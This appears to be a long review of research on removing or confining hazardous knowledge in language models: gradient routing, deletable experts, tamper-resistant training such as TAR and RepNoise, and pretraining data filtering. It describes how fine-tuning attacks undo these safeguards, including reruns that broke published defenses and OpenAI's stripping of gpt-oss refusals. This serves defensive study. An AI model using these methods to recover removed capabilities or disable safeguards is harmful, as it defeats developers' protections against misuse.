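An activation mask at unit h blocks the gradient before it reaches the incoming weight w, so w stays the same. The outgoing weight v still updates, because its gradient doesn't pass through h. If h belongs to the retain part, v therefore learns from forget text that the developer meant to keep out. The mask also blocks the gradient from passing through h to earlier layers, so the weights there receive an incomplete gradient, even those that are supposed to learn from the text.

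SGTM first calculates every gradient as in ordinary training, then sets the gradients for both w and v to zero. The forget weights therefore receive the same gradient they would have without a mask. In the same experiment, the activation-mask version was so disruptive that its final losses were about the same as those of a model one fifth of the way through training on filtered data.

Shilov and colleagues also tried letting both kinds of text update some of the weights like v. This improved the model's general knowledge scores, but at the same level of general performance, the method removed less of the targeted knowledge. One of these variants resembles memorization sinks, a 2025 method that confines memorized passages to chosen MLP units so that a developer can delete them.

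### Removing biology from a Wikipedia model

In the main experiment, Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 254 million weights on 3.7 billion tokens of English Wikipedia. The forget set was every article that Wikipedia's classifier placed under biology, about 3.7% of the tokens. They treated a random tenth of the other articles as labeled retain text and the rest as unlabeled.

A deletion can make a model assign extremely low probabilities to biology words, so a higher loss doesn't prove that the knowledge is gone. The researchers therefore adjusted each token's score after the deletion, using both biology and other text, before measuring the loss. They also checked individual tokens and found that the loss had risen moderately across many biology tokens instead of enormously on a few.

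After deletion, the SGTM model had the same biology loss that an ordinary model would reach with only about 1% of the full training compute. The equivalent figure was about 5% for a model trained without the biology articles, and about 4% for a model trained without the medicine, chemistry and environment articles as well.

A model trained on biology articles can retain less biology knowledge than one trained without them. The classifier gave each article only one subject, so biology facts remained in articles about other things. A filtered model learns those facts, while SGTM can absorb some of them into the forget part. The difference between 1% and 5% is small, though, and the measure is loss, because a model of this size is too weak for WMDP questions to be informative. The team got similar results when they removed military history and warfare instead.

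The model was also poor at biology before the deletion, when its biology loss matched that of an ordinary model at 15% of the training compute. Biology text could update only a very small part of the network, which couldn't learn much of the subject. When the team enlarged the forget part to 256 MLP units per layer and let biology text update some shared weights, the figure rose to 70% before deletion and 12% after it. The developer therefore has to choose between a more capable full model and more thorough removal, which matters if they want to keep the full model for trusted users.

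### GRAM: several removable modules

Roland and colleagues designed gradient-routed auxiliary modules, or GRAM, for this purpose. Published in July 2026, the method produces a single model from which a developer can switch off different subjects for different customers. In every layer, it places several small MLPs, the auxiliary modules, next to one large core MLP. Each module has its own subject. The layer adds up the outputs of whichever parts are switched on:

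output = core(input) + m₂ × module₂(input) + m₃ × module₃(input) + …

Each module's m is 1 (on) or 0 (off), and the core is always on. To withhold virology from a customer, the developer sets the virology module's m to 0.

Every training batch contains either core text or text from one auxiliary subject. Three settings control the training:

- How often batches of each auxiliary subject appear. In the main experiment, Roland and colleagues showed the model each subject three or four times as often as its share of the data.
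- The probability that an auxiliary batch also updates the core. Its own module is always on and always updates.
- The probability that a core batch switches on one random module, which then updates along with the core. This teaches the model to handle general text whether or not a module is active.

The middle setting deliberately lets a fraction of the virology batches update the core as well as the virology module. In the main experiment, that fraction was 0.5. A higher value makes the full model better at virology but leaves more virology knowledge behind after the module is deleted.

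The two-weight model gives a rough estimate of how much of the behavior the core learns. Suppose w1 is the core, w2 is the module, the learning rate is small, and w1 updates on only a share p of the steps. By the time the weights sum to 1, w1 has moved p times as far as w2, so it ends near p/(1 + p). With p = 0.5, a third of the behavior remains in the core after the module is deleted. The true share could be lower, because a real core also trains on far more general text, which may overwrite some of what it learned from the auxiliary batches. It could also be higher, because a real module has only a fraction of the core's capacity.

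Roland and colleagues measure performance with a compute ratio, the fraction of a normal model's training that would produce the same loss. A ratio of 1 means the model is as good as one trained normally on everything. In a small test on children's stories, using a model with 26 million weights, a topic whose module was on scored 0.99. Stories about a deadline, with their module off, scored 0.61, compared with 0.65 for a model that had never seen those stories. Both scores are well above zero because most of what helps to predict a story about a deadline is ordinary English. General performance was 0.94 for GRAM and 0.96 for the filtered models.

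The main experiment trained a model with 800 million weights on 16 billion tokens of general text and about 40 million tokens for each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. When every document was labeled, GRAM came close to the performance of models trained separately on filtered data, both on general text and on the four subjects, whether they were switched on or off. Turning on all four modules together did not hurt performance, even though the model had never run that way in training. Because each module can be switched on or off independently, one training run gives 16 versions of the model.

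A simpler method did about as well on most of these measures. It trains a model on general text alone and then adds a LoRA adapter for each subject. Performance generally fell when more than one adapter was active. Still, when the labels are complete and the developer needs only one subject at a time, this comparison gives little reason to prefer gradient routing. GRAM has a stronger advantage when the labels are incomplete.

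DEMix, a related earlier method (2021), also gives each subject its own expert, but text on that subject passes only through that expert, with no shared core MLP beside it. An expert for a rare subject therefore has to learn basic language from very little text. Absorption is also impossible, because an expert that doesn't run on a text can't reduce the error on it.

### Moving knowledge out of a finished model

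All of these routing experiments start before the model has learned the unwanted material. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2026) instead starts with pre-trained mixture-of-experts models. Its method, REX, creates new experts for the hazardous knowledge, trains the model to rely on them, and then deletes them. One of the test models, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, has 40 layers. Each layer has 256 experts, of which the router picks eight for each token, plus a shared expert that processes every token.

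Jin and colleagues first created the new experts by copying existing ones. In each layer, they counted how often the router chose each expert for hazardous biology text and for general web text, then copied the eight experts with the largest difference between the two. Suppose the router picks one expert for 30% of biology tokens and 28% of general tokens, and a second for 12% and 1%. The second is the better candidate because its difference is 11 points, compared with 2 for the first. Copying the first would mostly duplicate general ability.

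They also scaled down the weights of the eight originals, by half in the Qwen3.5 biology run. At full strength, the originals would have competed with their copies for biology text. Setting the originals' weights to zero would have severely damaged general ability.

The next stage trains the model on both kinds of text and freezes everything except the experts and the routers. Biology text can update only the new experts, and general text only the original ones. General text also can't use the new experts, because the method sets their router scores to minus infinity before the router makes its choice. General ability therefore depends on the original experts alone. Their biology knowledge receives no further training and gradually fades through catastrophic forgetting, which is usually unwanted but is part of this method.

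In the Qwen3.5 biology run, the learning rate for the new experts was zero, so they remained fixed copies and the biology text trained only the routers. The same was true in all three cybersecurity runs. In these four runs, the new experts had the knowledge from the start, and training only made the router use them and allowed the original experts to lose it.

### Two losses for the router

The new experts are useful for deletion only if the model depends on them for biology and not for other text. Jin and colleagues add two terms to the training loss to bring this about. The mass loss concerns the share of the router's weight, z, that goes to the new experts on average. In the Qwen3.5 biology run, it was

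- on biology text: 6 × max(0, 0.75 − z)
- on general text: max(0, z − 0.02)

If the new experts receive 60% of the weight on biology text, the penalty is 6 × 0.15, or 0.9. It disappears once they receive 75%.

A small average share does not guarantee that the router leaves the new experts out, since it could still select one of them and give it little weight. The rank loss deals with the selection itself. On general text, let h be the highest router score among the new experts and s the eighth-highest score among the original ones. The penalty is

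30 × max(0, 0.1 − (s − h))

If s is 2.00 and h is 1.95, the gap is 0.05 and the penalty is 1.5. The penalty is zero when the best new expert scores at least 0.1 below the last original expert the router would select. The method needs this loss because the minus-infinity rule applies only during this stage of training, and afterwards the router can select any expert.

Across the three models studied, the new experts' share of the router's weight on biology text rose from 17–27% to 65–76%. The separation was incomplete, because their share on general text reached 20% in one model, above the 2% target.

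The team then deleted the new experts and applied RMU to the remaining expert weights in three early layers. They added the RMU step because some hazardous knowledge remained in the original experts and in parts that the relocation training never changed, such as the attention heads.

### How much the cleanup contributes

In the best-known result, which is for biology, Qwen3.5 scored 80.8% on WMDP with the new experts and 32.4% without them. The team's other measurements separate the effect of the deletion from that of the cleanup.

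| Version of Qwen3.5 | WMDP biology | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 83.2% | 82.4% |
| After relocation, new experts in place | 81.8% | 80.4% |
| New experts deleted | 62.9% | 78.6% |
| New experts deleted, then RMU | 32.4% | 77.2% |
| Same model with the new experts put back | 80.8% | 80.1% |
| RMU on the original model, no relocation | 41.6% | 81.8% |

Relocation and deletion lowered the score by about 20 points from the original 83.2%, and the cleanup lowered it by another 30, about 60% of the total drop. RMU alone lowered the original model's score to 41.6%, so relocation and deletion added only 9 points to the drop from RMU. In the other two models, Intern-S2 and Gemma 4, they added 4 and 15 points.

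The 48-point gap between 80.8% and 32.4% doesn't measure how much knowledge had left the original experts. Putting the new experts back restores nearly the whole score, so they contain most of what the model needs to answer the questions. But the remaining network also contained much of this knowledge before the cleanup, when it scored 62.9%. This looks more like copying followed by partial forgetting than like moving knowledge.

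Deleting the new experts does affect biology specifically. On Intern-S2, before any cleanup, Jin and colleagues compared it with deleting the same number of randomly chosen original experts. Over five random draws, the biology score averaged 78.9%, close to the undamaged model's 79.4%. Deleting the new experts reduced it to 64.3%, while the MMLU score was about 82% either way. The loss of biology knowledge was therefore not just a result of having fewer experts. But eight experts drawn at random from 256 will mostly be ones that biology text rarely uses. A harder comparison would delete the experts that biology text used most in the original model, with no relocation.

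In the same model, the score after deletion was 68.4% when relocation training used only the gradient mask. Adding both the ban on new experts for general text and the two router losses lowered it to 64.3%, but adding only the ban raised it slightly, to 70.2%. In every version, most of the biology knowledge usable for answering WMDP questions stayed in the remaining network. Before any further fine-tuning, REX therefore depends heavily on RMU, the unlearning method it is meant to improve on. The argument for deleting experts as well as applying RMU rests mainly on how REX compares with RMU alone after that fine-tuning.

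## The view that weights can be made to resist later training

All the restrictions described so far depend on the developer running the training. A gradient mask is a few lines of the developer's code, and people who download a model and fine-tune it have no reason to include them. Deleting part of the network doesn't stop them either, since the two-weight model relearned its behavior as quickly as it had first learned it. Once the weights are public, the developer can influence later training only through the values the weights had at release. Supporters of tamper-resistant safeguards therefore look for values from which harmful fine-tuning makes little progress.

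Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Destructing Models*, called this task blocking. They wanted to make it so hard to adapt a model to a harmful task that an attacker "would rather start from scratch", while keeping the model useful for everything else. The attacker might need more examples, or more computing time because training converges more slowly. Task blocking can't make a harmful model harder to get than training a new one, because anyone can ignore the released weights and do that instead. But training a new large language model is very hard, so even a partial success could matter.

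### Same output, different learning speed

Two models can give identical answers and still differ in how fast they learn. Suppose the two-weight model multiplies its weights instead of adding them, so that it predicts w1 × w2 × x. As before, the correct answer is x, x is 1 and the learning rate is 0.5. The slopes are now

slope for w1 = (w1 × w2 − 1) × w2

slope for w2 = (w1 × w2 − 1) × w1

If either weight is 0, the model outputs 0, but the rate at which it learns depends on the other weight.

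| Weights at release | Output at release | Steps until the output passes 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 0 | 3 |
| 0 and 0 | 0 | Never |
| 0.01 and 0.01 | 0.0001 | 13 |

With both weights at 0, both slopes are 0 and training can't begin. A defender would like to release a model in this state, but the last row shows that a tiny change to the weights lets learning start. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, reject traps of this general kind as a defense for real networks. Points that gradient descent can't leave are rare in deep networks and very hard to find, and random noise in training can move the weights away from them.

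A defender could also try to move the weights far from any harmful solution. Rosati and colleagues think this would help little, because pre-trained weights are already close to good solutions for most tasks. They favor a third option, increasing the curvature of the loss, which is how fast its slope changes as the weights move.

High curvature in one direction can slow learning in all the others because it limits the learning rate, η. In plain gradient descent on a simple bowl-shaped loss, each step multiplies the remaining error along a direction by 1 − η × curvature. If the steepest direction has a curvature of 10,000, η must stay below 0.0002, or the error in that direction grows with every step. In a direction with a curvature of 1, each step then removes at most 0.02% of the error, so halving it takes about 3,500 steps. Without the steep direction, η could be 0.5, which would halve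 the error in one step.

### How TAR trains against simulated attacks

The best-known method is Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), which Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues introduced in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024). TAR repeatedly simulates an attacker's fine-tuning and adjusts the released weights until the simulated attacks fail, without aiming for any particular shape of the loss. Tamirisa and colleagues assume an attacker who can change every weight but won't spend a significant fraction of what pre-training cost.

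1. The developer gives the model an ordinary safeguard. For hazardous knowledge, Tamirisa and colleagues used a relative of RMU. This safeguard doesn't have to survive fine-tuning.
2. In the inner loop, the developer copies the weights and fine-tunes the copy on harmful text, as an attacker would.
3. A tamper-resistance loss measures how well the attack on the copy worked. It is low if the attack failed.
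4. In the outer loop, the developer changes the original weights, not the copy, in the direction that should lower this loss. A retain term in the same update protects general ability.
5. The developer discards the copy and starts again from the new weights. The knowledge experiments used 750 of these rounds.

If θ stands for the weights that the developer will release, the method minimizes

λ × (average over attacks of the tamper-resistance loss at attack(θ)) + (retain loss at θ)

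The number λ sets the balance between resistance and general ability. Tamirisa and colleagues set it to 4 for biology and cybersecurity and to 3 for chemistry. The retain loss combines next-token prediction on harmless text with a penalty like the one in RMU's retain term.

The outer loop depends on how a change to θ would affect the model after many steps of fine-tuning. Calculating this exactly requires differentiating through the whole attack, which takes a lot of computation. TAR instead treats the attack as a fixed shift, attack(θ) = θ + Δ, and applies the gradient measured at the attacked weights directly to θ. Suppose a weight is 2, the attack moves it to 5, and the tamper-resistance loss has a slope of 1 there. With a learning rate of 0.1, the released weight becomes 1.9, on the assumption that another attack would again add 3 and end at 4.9. This assumption is rough, because an attack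 from a different starting point can shift the weights by a different amount, but the next round simulates a new attack from the new weights.

The results depend heavily on the choice of tamper-resistance loss. Henderson and colleagues had tried to maximize the attacker's loss. When Tamirisa and colleagues did this with a language model, the attacker's loss rose sharply for the first few steps of the simulated attack and then fell. They got better results by maximizing the entropy of the attacked model's predictions, which rewards the model for spreading probability evenly over all possible tokens. By the end of TAR training, the simulated attacks failed at every step.

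### Adding noise and making attacks backfire

Representation noising, or RepNoise, involves no simulated attacks. Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Noising*, start from the observation that ordinary safety training leaves harmful abilities inside the model. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes the effect of fine-tuning as often just a "wrapper" around an existing ability, which later training can remove. RepNoise tries to destroy what lies under the wrapper by minimizing

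(loss on harmless text) + α × (distance of harmful representations from random noise) − β × (loss on harmful text)

The last term makes the model worse at predicting harmful text. Combined with only the harmless-text term, it gave little protection against stronger attacks. The team attributes this to the harmful representations keeping their structure. The noise term pushes the representations at every layer toward random noise that contains no information about the input. The harmful solution should then lie further below the starting point in the loss landscape, with fewer training paths leading to it.

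A later method, SEAM (2025), makes training on harmful text damage the model. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, explain that its main loss term pushes the gradients for harmful and harmless text in opposite directions. By the formula behind gradient projection, a small training step on harmful text, with gradient u and step size η, changes the loss on harmless text, with gradient g, by about −η(g·u). SEAM makes g·u negative, so the harmless loss rises, by about 0.08 per step if g·u = −0.8 and η = 0.1. An attacker who keeps training should end up with a model that is bad at everything, though the formula only describes small steps near the released weights.

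### The resistance first reported

Henderson and colleagues tested their idea on a small text classifier. They largely prevented it from learning to identify a person's gender while leaving it able to classify professions.

The first results on chatbots looked much stronger. Rosati and colleagues attacked a Llama 2 chat model with 7 billion weights by fine-tuning it on harmful questions and answers, then scored the harmfulness of its responses from 0 to 1. After training on 10,000 examples, the undefended model's score rose from 0.05 to between 0.72 and 0.74, while the model defended with RepNoise reached only 0.12 or 0.13.

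Tamirisa and colleagues applied TAR to a Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights and tested it with up to 26 fine-tuning attacks. The table gives accuracy on WMDP, where guessing scores 25%. The figures after the attacks are averages over all the attacks.

| Subject | No defense | RMU, before and after attacks | TAR, before and after attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5% | 31.2%, then 64.9% | 28.1%, then 35.2% |
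| Chemistry | 47.8% | 27.5%, then 46.0% | 28.4%, then 27.1% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 29.5%, then 42.2% | 23.6%, then 28.6% |

The attacks restored almost all the knowledge to the RMU model and very little to the TAR model. TAR also lowered accuracy in the other subjects of the MMLU exam by 10.6 points on average, compared with 2 points or less for RMU. Tamirisa and colleagues acknowledge that resistance varied when the attacker trained adapters instead of the full model. They expect that developers can close such gaps by adding the missing attacks to the simulations.

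TAR was less effective at preserving refusals. After fine-tuning attacks, an ordinary safety-trained model complied with 72.5% of a standard set of harmful requests, and the TAR version complied with 63.9%. TAR also lowered the model's conversation score from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10. The strong results are therefore for knowledge, and there is much less evidence that TAR can protect a tendency such as refusing.

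### Rerunning the attacks

In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) repeated the original tests on the published RepNoise and TAR models. The team included Henderson, who had helped propose task blocking.

Repeating an attack was sometimes enough to break the defense. Fine-tuning normally shuffles the training examples, so two runs with the same settings can give different results, but shuffling was turned off in the original RepNoise code. Qi and colleagues turned it on and ran each attack five times. At two of the three attack strengths, the most harmful run made the RepNoise model about as harmful as one with no defense. They also reran three attacks that TAR had reportedly resisted fully or in part. For each attack, the highest-scoring of five runs exceeded 60% on WMDP biology, close to the model's score before TAR.

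An attacker needs only one success, so averaging over attacks makes a defense look safer than it is. The version of TAR that Qi and colleagues examined reported an average over 28 attacks. The only two that used adapters largely broke the safeguard, as Tamirisa and colleagues had themselves found, but they made up only a fourteenth of the average.

Other small differences also affected the results. Attacks were more consistent and successful with a widely used fine-tuning program than with the defenders' own code. An early TAR model scored about 25% on WMDP biology in the usual test format, but above 45% when the researchers asked the same questions as a chat and read its free-text answers, so some of the knowledge that seemed to be missing was available without any fine-tuning.

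Tamirisa and colleagues then released a corrected model, after finding biology text in the data meant to preserve harmless abilities. The new version was no longer obviously altered in chat, but it often answered harmless questions such as "What is microbiology?" with nonsense. Its accuracy on grade-school math problems was 4.8%, compared with 74.4% without TAR. Its accuracy on MMLU, which Tamirisa and colleagues had used to check general ability, fell only from 65.7% to 55.0%, so MMLU didn't reveal most of the damage. The model also complied with more harmful requests than the original, 32% against 22% on one test.

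Qi and colleagues tested whether the two methods had removed the information they targeted by fine-tuning the models on data that contained none of it. A small set of harmless examples restored much of the RepNoise model's willingness and ability to answer harmful questions. Training the TAR model on its own retain set restored most of its score on hazardous biology. The reasoning behind relearning tests implies that the knowledge was still in the weights. Qi and colleagues suggest that TAR worked by making the first steps of fine-tuning unstable, which in some runs wrecked the model before it could recover the knowledge. When training remained stable, the protection largely disappeared.

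Tamirisa and colleagues first claimed resistance to as many as 5,000 steps of fine-tuning, but in the final version of their paper, from February 2025, they claim "hundreds of steps".

### A common set of attacks

Part of the disagreement came from each team choosing its own attacks and measures. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, February 2026) cites a review that found papers reporting resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps, while outside testers put the best defenses at several hundred. The benchmark applies the same nine attacks to every model. Six fine-tune the model on harmful data, two fine-tune it on harmless data to imitate accidental damage, and one disturbs its internal representations while it runs. For each model and attack, the benchmark tries 40 settings and keeps the most harmful result.

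The main comparison covers 21 open models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, with up to 8 billion weights. Five are versions of one Llama 3 model with different published defenses, including TAR. TamperBench measures harm with StrongREJECT, which scores answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1 based on whether the model complied and how specific and convincing the answer was. It measures general ability with MMLU-Pro, a knowledge and reasoning exam, and excludes results where the attack lowers the model's MMLU-Pro score by more than a tenth. Without this rule, some attacks produced models that complied with everything but had lost much of the ability that would make them dangerous.

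For every model, at least one attack raised the StrongREJECT harm score above 0.74. The undefended models with 7 or 8 billion weights reached 0.86 to 0.90. TAR lowered the highest score for Llama 3 by 0.12, the largest improvement of the five defenses, but the TAR model scored about 0.18 on MMLU-Pro before any attack, compared with 0.45 for the undefended model. Because StrongREJECT scores also depend on how specific and convincing the answers are, some of the 0.12 drop may reflect lower capability rather than greater safety.

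Hossain and colleagues then applied seven defenses to three models with 8 billion weights each. Four defenses changed the average harm score after malicious attacks by 0.04 or less on the two models for which they report this comparison. TAR reduced it from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two. Two others cut the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores to below 0.10, yet the attacked models still had average harm scores of at least 0.70.

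Larger models were no safer in a preliminary test. After harmful fine-tuning with an adapter, a Llama 3 model with 70 billion weights scored 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the version with 8 billion.

These results are more informative about refusals than about knowledge. TamperBench measures whether a model still refuses after tampering, while TAR's strongest claims were about hazardous facts. Qi and colleagues' WMDP tests do measure knowledge of such facts, but only for TAR and on one Llama 3 model. A newer benchmark, *TamperTest*, tests a model throughout fine-tuning instead of only before and after, which should make it easier to tell a defense that delays an attack from one that stops it.

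All these defenses also assume that the attacker will fine-tune the model. Kuo and colleagues found in May 2026 that defenses built to resist fine-tuning can fail against simpler changes.

### How much the defenses raise the cost

Defenders of this view can reply that a safeguard doesn't have to stop everyone. Qi and colleagues compare the problem to rating a burglar-resistant safe. A TL-15 rating certifies that a safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes, which is useful to know although every safe can be opened eventually. They accept that TAR and RepNoise may make attacks harder in some cases, but they object to claims that don't specify the tools or the time.

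In a 2026 paper, Rosati and colleagues took eight-billion-weight Llama models protected by various defenses and fine-tuned them on hazardous biology until they scored above 60% on WMDP. At the lowest of five learning rates, the model defended with TAR hadn't reached that score when the test ended. At the other four, it needed roughly three to seven times as many steps as the undefended model, but never more than about 130. The extra steps are trivial for anyone able to fine-tune a model of this size.

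The case for these defenses is stronger against accidents and weak attackers. Rosati and colleagues distinguish a "safety regime", where people fine-tune for ordinary reasons and might remove a safeguard by mistake, from a "security regime" with determined attackers. One of the defended models in TamperBench scored 0.26 for harm after fine-tuning on harmless data, compared with 0.35 for the undefended model, although malicious attacks still made the two equally harmful. Hossain and colleagues also tried a much weaker attack and tuned two defenses against it. One of these, Booster, lowered one model's harm score after the attack from 0.56 to 0.07. No defense they tuned got the score below 0.82 against the full-strength version of the same attack.

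Rosati and colleagues' own method, SpecDef, goes much further in making relearning difficult. It enlarges certain values in a few weight matrices, which greatly increases the curvature of the loss, and adds layers that cancel the effect on the model's output. Benchmark scores barely change, and the procedure took less than 15 seconds for a model with 20 billion weights. When the values were enlarged enough, ordinary fine-tuning broke the language models before they could reliably relearn anything. More sophisticated optimizers didn't prevent this.

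However, SpecDef in its present form slows all fine-tuning, whatever the data. It therefore fails one of the conditions that Rosati and colleagues set in 2024 for a good defense, which is that people can still train the model on harmless tasks. Being able to do this is a large part of the reason to publish weights.

It doesn't provide security against experts either. Rosati and colleagues prove that an attacker who understands the defense can undo it by making the model larger, with effort that grows in proportion to the added size. Their experiments confirm that this effort rises only with the logarithm of the defender's multiplier, so making the defense ten times stronger adds only a fixed amount of effort. Under the theorem's assumptions, the same holds for any method that works by slowing convergence. They conclude that lasting protection would need a different principle.

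Tamirisa and colleagues propose patching as a remedy. Kuo and colleagues offer one such patch, an extra training objective that developers can add to existing defenses, and it lowers the success rates of the attacks they studied by 10–20%. But developers can't patch the weights once they are published, and attackers can then study them for years and need to find only one gap.

### Fine-tuning a model for harm before release

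If safeguards in the weights won't hold, a developer can instead assess how dangerous the model would be without them. According to *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025), public disclosures don't suggest that developers of open models thoroughly test what their models can do without safeguards.

OpenAI did this in August 2025 for gpt-oss, its open-weight model with about 120 billion weights. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) played the role of an attacker with strong technical skills and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to train such a model from scratch. In one round of reinforcement learning, they rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, and its refusals fell to nearly 0% with little loss of ability. In further training, they tried to make the model as capable as possible in biology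 and cybersecurity.

The model's biology scores rose substantially, partly because it had stopped refusing and partly because it had become better at the tasks. To judge whether the result was dangerous, Wallace and colleagues compared it with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its "High" risk level. In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The fine-tuned gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and did worse on the other three. On outside tests by SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies risks from biotechnology, it scored about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1, a leading open model at the time.

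Cybersecurity training made little difference. The original model had never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove, and most of its failures came from general weaknesses such as poor time management. The model solved none of the simulated network attacks without hints, before or after the extra training.

OpenAI released the model, and these results contributed to the decision. Wallace and colleagues assume that an attacker can remove every refusal, so the reasoning behind the release doesn't rely on tamper resistance. It relies on the claims that gpt-oss was not capable enough to be dangerous in absolute terms and that it added little to the risk from open models already available. The second claim has some margin for error, because the team fine-tuned gpt-oss but not the rival models it was compared with. But Wallace and colleagues warn against relying on that claim alone,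 since many small increases in risk could add up to a dangerous level over a series of releases.

Their estimate of the worst case may also be too low, because the training data was fairly small and the surrounding tools were simple. An attacker might gain more by pre-training the model further on the hazardous documents that OpenAI filtered out.

The argument from limited capability also weakens as open models improve. Wallace and colleagues thought even small open models might eventually reach the High level if progress continued at a similar pace. They wrote that releasing models safely would then probably require new approaches. Their first example was a method "to prevent users from tuning the model towards certain tasks", for which they cited TAR and self-destructing models.

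## The view that the material must be kept out of training

OpenAI filtered hazardous biology text out of the pre-training data for gpt-oss, according to the model card that Fortune (2025) quotes. Supporters of data filtering want to control what a model learns from instead of which weights update. An attacker can't use a clever prompt or a little fine-tuning to uncover knowledge that never entered the weights.

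In the two-weight model, filtering means never training on an example of the material, so both weights stay at 0 and there is nothing to delete. Confinement is meant to achieve the same result after training on everything, so Cloud, Shilov, Roland and their colleagues all trained filtered models as a standard for comparison. A confinement method meets that standard if, after the deletion, its model is as bad at the forget set as a filtered model and needs as much fine-tuning to relearn it. The standard allows some knowledge of the forget set, as Shilov and colleagues' filtered Wikipedia model showed.

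### Filtering a language model's training data

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-weight language models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. They wanted the models to lack the knowledge that WMDP's biology questions test.

Their filter has two stages. The first checks each document against a list of 6,178 terms that another language model extracted from about 15,000 papers on hazardous biology. About 92% of documents contain fewer than two of these terms and stay in the training data. The rest go to a classifier, a small language model that the team fine-tuned on about 198,000 labeled documents to estimate the probability that a text is hazardous. The team removes any document with an estimated probability above 0.0105, a very low threshold, because they preferred to remove too much rather than too little. Building and running the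 filter added less than 1% to the compute used for training.

The team also tried the keyword list alone, which discarded 8.4% of the pre-training documents. A mixed version used the list alone for the first 500 billion tokens and both stages for the last 50 billion, which contained more scientific text.

Before testing, O'Brien and colleagues dropped 405 WMDP questions that three other models had answered correctly from the options alone. They also ran a version of the test that hides the options and checks which answer the model assigns the highest probability.

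| Filter | WMDP biology, options shown | WMDP biology, options hidden | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Keywords only | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Mixed | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |

With the options hidden, the filtered models scored close to the 25% expected from guessing. General ability barely changed. The higher average in the last row comes almost entirely from one reading test, so it is weak evidence that filtering helps.

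Anthropic reported a smaller effect the same month. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the pretraining data. Accuracy on WMDP questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, a loss of a third of the model's margin over random guessing. Scores for general knowledge, code and prose didn't fall significantly. But the unfiltered model's WMDP score was already low, which left little room for an effect, and the team didn't test whether fine-tuning could restore the knowledge.

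Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens instead of whole documents. They replaced each unwanted token with a placeholder and didn't train the model to predict it. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and tried to preserve the model's knowledge of biology. At 1.8 billion weights, the model trained on filtered documents predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with a thirtieth of the compute. The model trained with token filtering did only as well as an unfiltered model trained with less than one seven-thousandth of the compute. Both kinds of filtering became more effective as the models grew.

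### How much fine-tuning undoes a filter

O'Brien and colleagues attacked their models with up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of hazardous-biology papers. They report that the filtered models resisted more than ten times as much fine-tuning as models with safeguards added after training. The main such safeguard was circuit breaking, which trains adapters to turn the representations of harmful text away from their original directions. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking but left the filtered models' scores unchanged, as one would expect if those models had no hidden knowledge to restore.

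Stephen Casper, one of the researchers, told the University of Oxford (2025) that the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts". This claim is too strong, because a filtered model can still learn the subject from new text. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) treat 305 million tokens as the upper limit on the training needed to recover a filtered capability, and estimate that one such run costs about $50 in computing time.

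O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not many. They expect the text to be harder to get than the computing time. Making the WMDP datasets and questions cost over $200,000, and they cover only a fairly harmless proxy for the dangerous material. So the protection depends partly on how scarce the removed documents are outside the developer's collection.

In experiments with smaller models, filtering was easier to undo. With a model of 1.8 billion weights, Rathi and Radford needed only 1.5 times as many tokens to undo document filtering as to undo RMU, but 13 times as many to undo token filtering. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) removed the most medical fifth of the training text for a model with one billion weights. Training the model on about 100,000 tokens of medical papers, roughly the length of a novel, brought its loss on such papers back to that of an unfiltered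 model.

The difference between 100,000 and 305 million tokens is probably largely due to the tests. Glarou and Jaggi measured how well the model predicted medical papers, and a model can improve at that by learning the papers' style and vocabulary. O'Brien and colleagues asked their models questions that require particular facts. Those models were also larger and had trained on far more text.

Glarou and Jaggi then used some of the removed documents as negative examples, taking one step after every 50 ordinary training steps to make the model worse at predicting them. Undoing this took 2.1 million tokens of fine-tuning, 20 times as many as undoing the filter alone, and the model's loss on general text rose only slightly. In a model with 113 million weights, it took only 3 times as many tokens as undoing the filter. Other methods can therefore exceed the standard set by a filtered model,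 although 2.1 million tokens is still a short fine-tuning run.

Training on false information worked less well. When O'Brien and colleagues trained filtered models on documents full of incorrect biology, the models' WMDP scores often rose. The team suspects that the fake documents exposed the models to enough biological concepts to improve their guesses.

### Filtering viruses out of protein models

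A protein language model trains on sequences of amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, by predicting ones that have been hidden. Biologists use such models to design proteins and predict the effects of mutations, and developers usually publish the weights. Maiwald and colleagues, some of them from the UK AI Security Institute, trained such models with 8 million to 3 billion weights. Their widest filter removed all viral proteins and their close relatives, which made up 4.8% of the training sequences.

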